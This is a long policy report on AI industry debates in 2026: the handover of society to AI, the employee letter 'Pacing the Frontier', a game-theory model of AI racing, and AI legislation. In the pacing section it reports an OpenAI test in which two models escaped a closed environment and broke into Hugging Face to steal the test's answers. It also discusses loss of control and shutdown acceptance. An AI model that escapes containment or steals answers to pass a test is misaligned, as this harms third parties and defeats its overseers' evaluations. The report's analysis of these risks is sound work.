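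Competition adds to the problem. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, observed that opposing a handoff in principle is easy, but that organisations keep "giving more of oneself" to AI because those that do so succeed. A company that returned decisions to humans would be at a disadvantage to rivals that did not.

In reply, Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, suggests using AI to monitor and control other AI, so that well-behaved systems stay ahead of dangerous ones and people stay in charge of both. But according to Mowshowitz, Barak believes that the current path leads to a quick loss of control. His plan depends on limiting how fast AI advances, and he has no good method for doing that. Another reply is that the most extreme kinds of disempowerment would require enormously powerful AI systems, and that predictions of such power are still speculative. This is a reason to doubt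 the worst outcome, but it doesn't show that people could reverse a handover.

### Driverless cars as a test

Supporters of handing decisions to AI often point to driverless cars. They argue that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less or not at all.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers ("Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...", Fortune, November 2026). Waymo was assessing its own product, so the figure deserves caution, but only a very large error could erase a gap of that size. If the figure is roughly right, keeping the cars off the streets where they do well means that more people get hurt.

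Even so, we can't learn much about deaths from Waymo's record. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to have only about three deaths over Waymo's 270 million miles. With numbers this small, luck could easily hide a real difference in either direction.

The injury figure also doesn't show when a car disregards human authority, such as by driving around a police block. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. If that is right, these incidents would not have changed the injury figure.

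Revocation worked, though, when California withdrew permission for one type of road. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, and a week later its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. The state could do this without much disruption because the taxis are a small part of traffic and almost everyone who needed the freeway could still get a human driver. A ban would be much more disruptive in a country where few people had learned to drive. Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of them still without a fix, according to "Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day" (Carscoops, November 2026). Unlike one driver's bad habits, a fault in shared software can affect a whole fleet at once.

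Waymo's cars are a fair argument for letting AI decide some kinds of cases. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, millions of similar trips allow a comparison, and a regulator independent of Waymo can end the arrangement. An AI system that sorts emergency patients could meet much the same conditions if the hospital keeps enough trained staff to take over.

Running a society does not meet these conditions. People disagree about what a good tax system or foreign policy would achieve, so no single number could show that AI was better at it. A country can't try two governments at once and compare the results. Above all, California could overrule Waymo because the state's authority did not come from the cars. If an AI system held the state's authority, there might be no comparable body to overrule it. AI's better driving is therefore hardly any evidence that handing over government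 would be safe.

### What the other companies' leaders want

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." An Anthropic employee had earlier announced that he and Claude had worked out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Wang accused the industry of "lazy thinking" in treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left, according to IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026).

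Wang also finds it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without constraint, or AI a thousand times more capable than they are, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). If he is right, a promise never to hand over authority is not enough, because people could lose it without agreeing to give it up. The companies, including Meta, would have to avoid building such a system.

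Sam Altman presents handing decisions to AI more as a choice. He told the UN Security Council in September that autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control", and in November he called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". On 30 November he and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

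Their colleague Ball had called the opposing view the "silent consensus" in an October lecture at Harvard. OpenAI published a version on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that it gave Ball's own views. He argued that much of the AI industry expects machines to replace people as the driving force of society, and to run companies and governments because they will do it better. He said people in the industry share this expectation "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball said that he despised the consensus. He felt that a positive vision of how human institutions could work alongside the new technology was missing.

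It is hard to say how common the view is. Ball told Axios that it is extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, and that some of them think it is good. Williams cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that the share is higher inside the companies. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, has rejected the consensus that Ball describes.

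Ball's evidence against inevitability comes mostly from the labour market. He argued that if someone had described today's AI to believers five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. The labour studies support him on total employment so far. It also matters, by his own account of power, that states still get their revenue from people's work. But displacement can continue even if it has been slower than some expected. Ball admitted that he could be wrong, and thought that if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by humans, people might have to abandon many of the principles on which liberalism rests.

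Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, is the most fatalistic of the group. He has said for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", although he also backs technology that would keep people competitive by connecting their brains to computers. He predicts this outcome but does not wish for it, and he endorsed Wang's warning.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task ("Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", THE Journal, September 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. It also must not pursue unauthorised goals or change its behaviour when it detects a test, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026).

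The draft is more specific than most of the speeches, but Microsoft had not yet used it in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. It also covers only part of the problem, since a model that always accepts shutdown does not help a hospital that can no longer operate without it.

### What the companies agree on

Altman, Wang and Amodei all say that people should keep authority over society's future, and all three work for companies that build systems to do more with less supervision. Amodei emphasized this contrast in his reply, accusing unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026).

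Critics outside the companies make a similar complaint about all of them, including Anthropic. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that nobody voted for trying to build machines that replace people, so appealing to democratic processes is hard to reconcile with building them. Mowshowitz thinks company leaders know handover is unwanted but have no better plan. He thinks every other alternative he knows of is worse, except not building superintelligent AI.

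Amodei's distinction between doing a task and governing is hard to apply to Anthropic's own engineering. The company said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September, and in its filing for the public offering it described the way successive models speed each other up as a "closed loop". Each piece of code is a task of the kind Amodei is glad to delegate, but together the pieces help determine what the next model will be like. If engineers approve code faster than they can understand it, they have handed over a class of decisions without choosing to. Amodei himself named AI development without adequate human supervision as one of the places where people may have to slow AI down or stop it.

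## Should AI development be slowed, and who should decide?

In July 2026, four months before the argument about handover became public, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible.

### What the letter asked for

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. It started from the companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research. If they are, society might need more time. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, so that the world could deliberately pace automated AI development.

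The letter's signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, set a threshold for a slowdown, or say who would order one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this restraint helped the letter attract so many names, because people could want the option of slowing down without thinking it was time to use it or agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

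The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that akrolsmir saved that day lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of all the signatories, 267 had withheld their names. The programmer Simon Willison found 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

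Most employees did not sign, at least in the first days. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz relayed, divided each company's early signatures by its number of staff on LinkedIn and got 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These shares are rough, partly because some Google signatories work outside DeepMind. Mowshowitz also noted that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

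A much larger share of senior scientists signed, including Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed. Dario Amodei was the only chief executive among the twenty names at the top.

The signatories gave very different reasons in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI can improve itself to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". His colleague Micah Carroll thought that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing heavy-handed and potentially extreme, but argued that nobody could safely invent it during a crisis. Danny Sawyer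 of Google feared that pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

Others worried about who would control AI. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power over AI in a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI indicated that his endorsement was "a bit conflicted" because he firmly opposes regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. The signers' reasons vary too much for their signatures to be treated as votes for slowing down.

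Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools, while OpenAI said the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Signing carried little risk for employees whose company had helped write the letter, so it is weaker evidence of dissent than it may look. It is better evidence that the worry has spread beyond safety teams. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic (the stage that produces the base models behind Claude), wrote that models do more of the work every month and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society.

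Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter too soft. Its opening sentence says only that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed", which he considered mild when experts disagree over whether the technology's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, though he found the words "may need" evasive. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording understated the danger but thought a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

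### Why companies race when both would rather slow down

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two equal companies, A and B, share a market worth 10 points. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 9 and the other 1. Each company that races also makes a serious accident more likely, which lowers each company's expected score by 3 points.

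| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| A races | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by slowing and 6 by racing (9 − 3). If B races, A gets −2 by slowing (1 − 3) and −1 by racing (5 − 3 − 3). Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get −1 each, although they would get 5 each if both slowed.

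A company gains from racing because it wins 4 extra points of the market and takes on only 3 points of risk. Its rival bears another 3 points of risk and loses sales. Neither company counts the harm to everyone else.

Now suppose a government fines companies 3 points if it catches them racing. If inspectors catch one breach in five, the expected fine is 0.6 points, which is less than the 1 point a company gains by racing, so both companies still race. If inspectors catch half, the expected fine rises to 1.5 points and slowing becomes the better choice. In a single round, deterring racing therefore requires both detection and a penalty.

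Alternatively, a single accident with self-improving AI might ruin everyone, so a second racer would add hardly any risk. Suppose each company loses 5 points whether one or both race. If B slows, A gets 5 by slowing too and 4 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. But if B races, A gets −4 by slowing and 0 by racing, so it races too.

| Version | If the rival slows, you get | If the rival races, you get | Best choice |
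|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5 by slowing, 6 by racing | −2 by slowing, −1 by racing | Race |
| Fine of 3, 20% of breaches caught | 5 by slowing, 5.4 by racing | −2 by slowing, −1.6 by racing | Race |
| Fine of 3, 50% of breaches caught | 5 by slowing, 4.5 by racing | −2 by slowing, −2.5 by racing | Slow |
| One shared loss of 5 if anyone races | 5 by slowing, 4 by racing | −4 by slowing, 0 by racing | Do what the rival does |

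Game theorists call the last version an assurance game. In this game, companies will slow down without the threat of fines if they have good evidence that their rivals have slowed. Some signatories seem to think they are in this situation. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, and Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone sees that everyone else wants to slow down. If they are right, inspectors matter much more than penalties, but if the original numbers are more accurate, the race would continue even if every researcher in the industry signed a letter.

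Real companies also compete for years, so one that breaks an agreement can expect its rival to race in the next round. That threat normally encourages cooperation, but it may fail here because a company that reaches recursive self-improvement first might pull so far ahead that the competition ends.

### What the two-company model leaves out

A company or country that is well ahead can slow down for a while and still lead. Amodei made this argument about countries in an interview with ChinaTalk. If the United States were two years ahead of China, he said, it might spend six months of that lead on making its systems safe. If the two were evenly matched, the United States would have to fear both Chinese domination and unsafe Chinese systems, and would have no good options. A company or country that is behind, however, may see a slowdown as an agreement to stay behind.

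AI development also involves more than two players. Some companies publish open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Nobody can recall those models later, and their developers may never join an agreement. Even among willing participants, an agreement becomes harder to maintain as their number grows. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all ten would keep it is only about 35%.

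China raises a different problem because no government can fine both American and Chinese companies for racing. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought that American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China had shown a desire to cooperate on safety. The letter's request for an international effort is compatible with both views.

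### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A company is not really a single player either, because its staff can refuse to take part. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned and said he was leaving the industry, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

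Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure, though he did not allege that it was fake. He said that researchers can see the hazards but continue because they think a rival would otherwise get there first, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. His complaint was about the race itself, and the press accounts mention no hidden accident or broken law. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and he denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

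Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and had also signed the letter. He wrote that Coxon was right that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but that it still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and might not be on course to find one.

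His 10% figure is a personal judgement, without the kind of evidence that crash records provide for estimates of road deaths. His statement that there is no plan carries more weight, because he helps run the work it describes and it is awkward for his employer.

Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but drew opposite conclusions about whether to stay in their jobs. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can reasonably stay at an AI company only if the company makes that outcome less likely. Amodei has made that claim about Anthropic since founding it. Coxon evidently stopped believing it, or decided that it did not excuse taking part. The public record doesn't show which of them is right, because answering that would require knowing how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

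### Amodei's essay and OpenAI's September response

In September, four days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. But earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going. By June, Anthropic was calling for a globally coordinated mechanism that would make a pause possible.

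Amodei gave two reasons, and Coxon's resignation was not one of them. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was beginning. His other reason was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. During a test of their hacking ability, two of its models had broken out of a closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar motives could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

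That forecast is specific enough to check by September 2027. The incident shows that the models would attack outsiders to finish a task. It is weaker evidence for the predicted scale of the damage, which depends on how fast hacking skills improve and how well defenders use the same tools.

Amodei then set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators who work inside it access close to that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
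2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the payoff table's terms, the plan's evaluators provide the evidence that a rival has slowed, and government support could provide the penalty. The evaluators can do little about the pace of development unless there is an agreement for them to check. In September, Anthropic promised to do only the evaluator part of the plan on its own, and it gave no figure for how much it would slow.

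Amodei said he would spend the extra time on alignment, and he believed that a year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that period could not act coherently or deceive people. Studying them to learn about today's risks, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. His argument is a good answer to the common objection that delay only postpones the danger, provided that companies move people and computing power to safety work.

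OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told staff at an all-hands meeting that the company might slow down alongside its rivals, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Then, on 12 September, he said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that he accepted that putting safety first would have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly.

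Elon Musk also reacted favourably. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that by the end of that Saturday, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. An assurance game would predict such quick agreement, since each company has less to fear once the others have spoken. But the companies might also have agreed quickly if agreeing required nothing of them. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had promised to give evaluators access and to be willing to slow down together, which is still some way short of a limit.

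### The limits proposed in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to calling for a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He said Anthropic had begun to follow the framework voluntarily. He still rejected stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and the world would lose great benefits.

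OpenAI's leaders also proposed limits that month. Pachocki described his proposed limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In a statement on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman called for a cap on superintelligence relative to people.

A speed limit on AI development would let AI become as capable as anyone liked, provided that it got there gradually enough for safety research to keep up. A limit on capability relative to people would hold AI at some distance from human ability, perhaps permanently, unless people themselves became more capable. Someone who thinks that alignment is difficult but solvable has reason to prefer the speed limit. The capability limit makes more sense to someone who, like Alexandr Wang, doubts that people could control AI far beyond their own abilities.

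Regulators would have to measure something in either case. A cap on computing power is fairly easy to check, but it doesn't limit progress from better algorithms. A cap on the share of research that AI does would target recursive self-improvement more directly, but that share is hard to define. For example, OpenAI's count of its agents' running time does not show how much they contributed to progress. In her comment on the letter, Song warned against arbitrary thresholds that hold back useful work without capturing the real risk.

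A limit must also cover all of a company's work. A law that applied only to named models would probably reduce total training as little as OpenAI's restriction of Astra did in August.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a broader criticism of Amodei's case for building frontier AI. Amodei justifies it by a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices put pressure on rivals to adopt them. He concedes that this pressure is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate, so speeding everyone up to spread them does more harm than good. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument if Hubinger is right that no plan for superintelligence exists, because companies can't copy a safety method that nobody has developed.

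### The case against slowing down

A common objection to slowing AI development is that China would benefit. Leavy (2026) made that case in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and praised President Trump's instincts about the race. To address this concern, Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while slowing development in the United States. Anthropic has also argued that a large American lead in computing power would make safety talks with China more likely to succeed.

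In Amodei's example, the United States gives up six months of a two-year lead. The actual lead may be shorter, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the American frontier. Taking an extra year or two for safety could use up the whole lead unless China also slowed or ran short of chips. A long slowdown would therefore nearly require Amodei's third step, the global one, which he expects to be among the hardest to achieve.

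*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) challenges the assumption behind both positions. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard finds it unclear which capabilities such a lead would involve, how long it would last, or how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. If China raced harder in response, export controls would make Amodei's third step more difficult.

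Supporters of open-weight models have a different complaint. Any strict system of pacing would probably have to restrict the release of the most capable weights, since nobody can control a model once it is published. Pacing would not affect older and smaller open models if it applied only to the frontier. Shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, several of the same companies had backed a letter in defence of open weights, which praised the tradition of learning from and building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign it. In its own statement three days later, the company said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, according to Willison. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI pointed to a risk that rules for public models alone would push the most advanced capabilities into private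 systems that only a few people can use or inspect.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a similar case for openness in June 2025, more than a year before the letter. He argued that companies should develop AI in the open if they want it to be safe, and accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied this. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but it does not help much if the fault is that a model can break into other people's computers, because attackers get the model at the same time as researchers. Nvidia would also sell fewer chips in a slowdown, just as Anthropic might benefit from one.

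Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing its public offering and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei wanted an exemption from US antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called this a ruse. Their suspicion has a sound economic basis, because competitors that jointly hold back better products are doing what a cartel does, whatever their motive. They could sell their existing models for longer and spend less on new ones.

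The charge that Anthropic wants to freeze its own lead is less plausible than the charge that all the large companies would gain at the expense of newcomers. Altman and Musk welcomed the plan, even though a freeze would have kept their companies behind. Lawmakers could reduce the large companies' advantage by limiting only the largest training runs, which newcomers can't afford anyway, and by having public officials set the limits instead of the companies. An antitrust exemption could cover safety standards and the pace of development while leaving price-fixing illegal.

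Slowing AI development could also delay treatments that would save lives. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 6 million preventable deaths.

Those six million deaths would be terrible, but they amount to less than 0.1% of humanity. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point. Hubinger puts that chance above 10%. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten and the chance is about 1%, a delay that removed about a tenth of the remaining risk would be enough. The argument fails for anyone who thinks the danger is negligible or that companies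 would waste the time. People could also keep using existing models in medicine while companies developed more advanced ones more slowly.

Money may be a stronger obstacle to a slowdown than any of these arguments. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. A government that ordered a slowdown would risk reducing the savings of millions of voters to protect them from a disaster that most of them have never seen.

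AI companies know the most about the technology, but they profit from it, and Coxon and Karpf both object to letting them decide how fast to develop it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he strongly agreed with his company's stated view that democratic processes should set the pace. He added that voters and lawmakers cannot do this without information about what the companies train and use internally. Voters and lawmakers now get most of that information from the companies.

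### Whether to release the strongest models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that some AI company staff doubt whether the strongest models can be released. A company that holds a model back can use it only internally, give a few outsiders access, or stop training more capable models, and the companies have tried versions of all three.

Restricting a model to internal use keeps it away from criminals, but it does not slow automated AI research, which takes place inside the companies. It could also widen the gap between what a company can do and what the public knows about. Nor does it contain a model that can break out. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

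Releasing a model to a limited group first lets defenders use it before attackers can. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, according to Epoch AI's "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026). Whoever selects the organisations has a good deal of power, and the US government has begun to share that power. According to Nolan, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, and Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

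Stopping further training is the only one of the three that directly limits what AI can do. It is also the one by which a company acting alone loses the most, for the reasons in the payoff table. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause training, and the company deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Neither company has accepted a lasting halt.

In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated restriction as a stage before release. About two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI confined work on Astra in early August because of its possible hacking ability. By 11 September Astra was public, and demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

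Releasing a model that was first held back may be reasonable if the safeguards improved enough in the meantime. Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released would need to see a case in which a company held a model back permanently because the safeguards had not improved enough. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he made that promise in a parenthesis and gave no test for when it would apply.

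## Which AI laws have the companies backed or opposed, and where did their staff differ?

Every large AI company says it supports some regulation. Their letters and testimony on particular bills are more informative, because a bill specifies duties and penalties. The companies have fought over whether states or Congress should write the rules, whether a developer should need permission to release a model or only have to publish its safety plans, and who should pay if a model causes a disaster.

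### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI. The agency would set safety standards and could revoke the licence of any company that broke them. On 8 May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him how a European-style system of prior approval would affect America's race with China. Altman said it would be "disastrous" and asked for a single, light-touch federal framework.

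Cruz's question invited that answer, so Altman may not have been rejecting every kind of licence. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and he had asked for one. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* lists the industry's 2023 enthusiasm for regulation among its "fickle policy promises". A new administration that disliked regulation had also taken office between Altman's request and his answer to Cruz, which gave every company a reason to ask for less.

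OpenAI has since partly returned to its earlier position. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the federal testing OpenAI wants could shift safety policy towards preventing harm instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. He did not say whether a model that failed the tests could still be sold. Anthropic has been more explicit. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft.

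People who favour prior approval point out that regulators can't undo some harms after the fact, such as the release of a pathogen that a model helped someone make. Opponents answer that no one yet knows which tests a model should have to pass, so officials would either guess or rely on the companies' own experts. A slow and expensive licence would also protect established companies from newcomers. Transparency rules cost less and produce evidence that a later licensing system would need, but a company can comply with them by publishing a poor safety plan and following it.

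### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, came closer to prior approval than any frontier AI law a US state has since enacted. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, but the state's attorney general could have sued them. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis describes committee amendments that would have placed oversight under a new Board of Frontier Models and required outside audits from 2028.

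Jason Kwon opposed the bill on OpenAI's behalf in a letter to Wiener that August. He argued that the federal government should handle AI's national security risks, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to every company doing business in the state, wherever it was based, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. He added that it asked companies to formalise safety tests they had already publicly promised. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it.

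In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers made changes, including removing the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had happened. It argued that companies would design better precautions if they had to answer for the results than if officials prescribed the details. Lawmakers made many of the changes. On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said that Anthropic was not certain of this. He did not ask Newsom to sign it.

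On 9 September more than 100 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help people attack critical infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers. Signatories still working at OpenAI, Google and Meta were contradicting their employers, while those at Anthropic and xAI went only a little further than their chief executives. The signatories were a tiny fraction of the companies' combined workforce, so the letter proves that some staff dissented but not that dissent was common.

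Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, had already answered Kwon's letter. They said they had resigned because they lost trust that the company would develop its systems safely. Saunders also appeared on 17 September at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on insiders' views of AI oversight. *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) contains a transcript.

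Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, which the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis quotes, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous in sensitive uses. That objection is fair for everyday harms but weaker for the catastrophes the bill addressed, since the abilities that might cause them have usually appeared in the largest models first.

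### The federal moratorium and the European code

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to free AI companies from the growing number of state rules, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. House Republicans then passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them.

Amodei criticized the moratorium in the *New York Times* on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that AI was changing too fast for the country to spend a decade with neither state action nor a national policy. He wanted Congress to require companies to publish their safety policies, and he accepted that this federal standard could replace state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore both willing to accept preemption, but OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in exchange, while Anthropic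 wanted a binding law first.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed it.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they will comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories that develop the most capable models commit to assessing and reducing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, although Google warned that Europe's rules could slow AI there. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the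 Act.

The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, so signing was a limited concession. Signatories got a clearer way to comply with the Act, and OpenAI soon tried to use its signature in the United States.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

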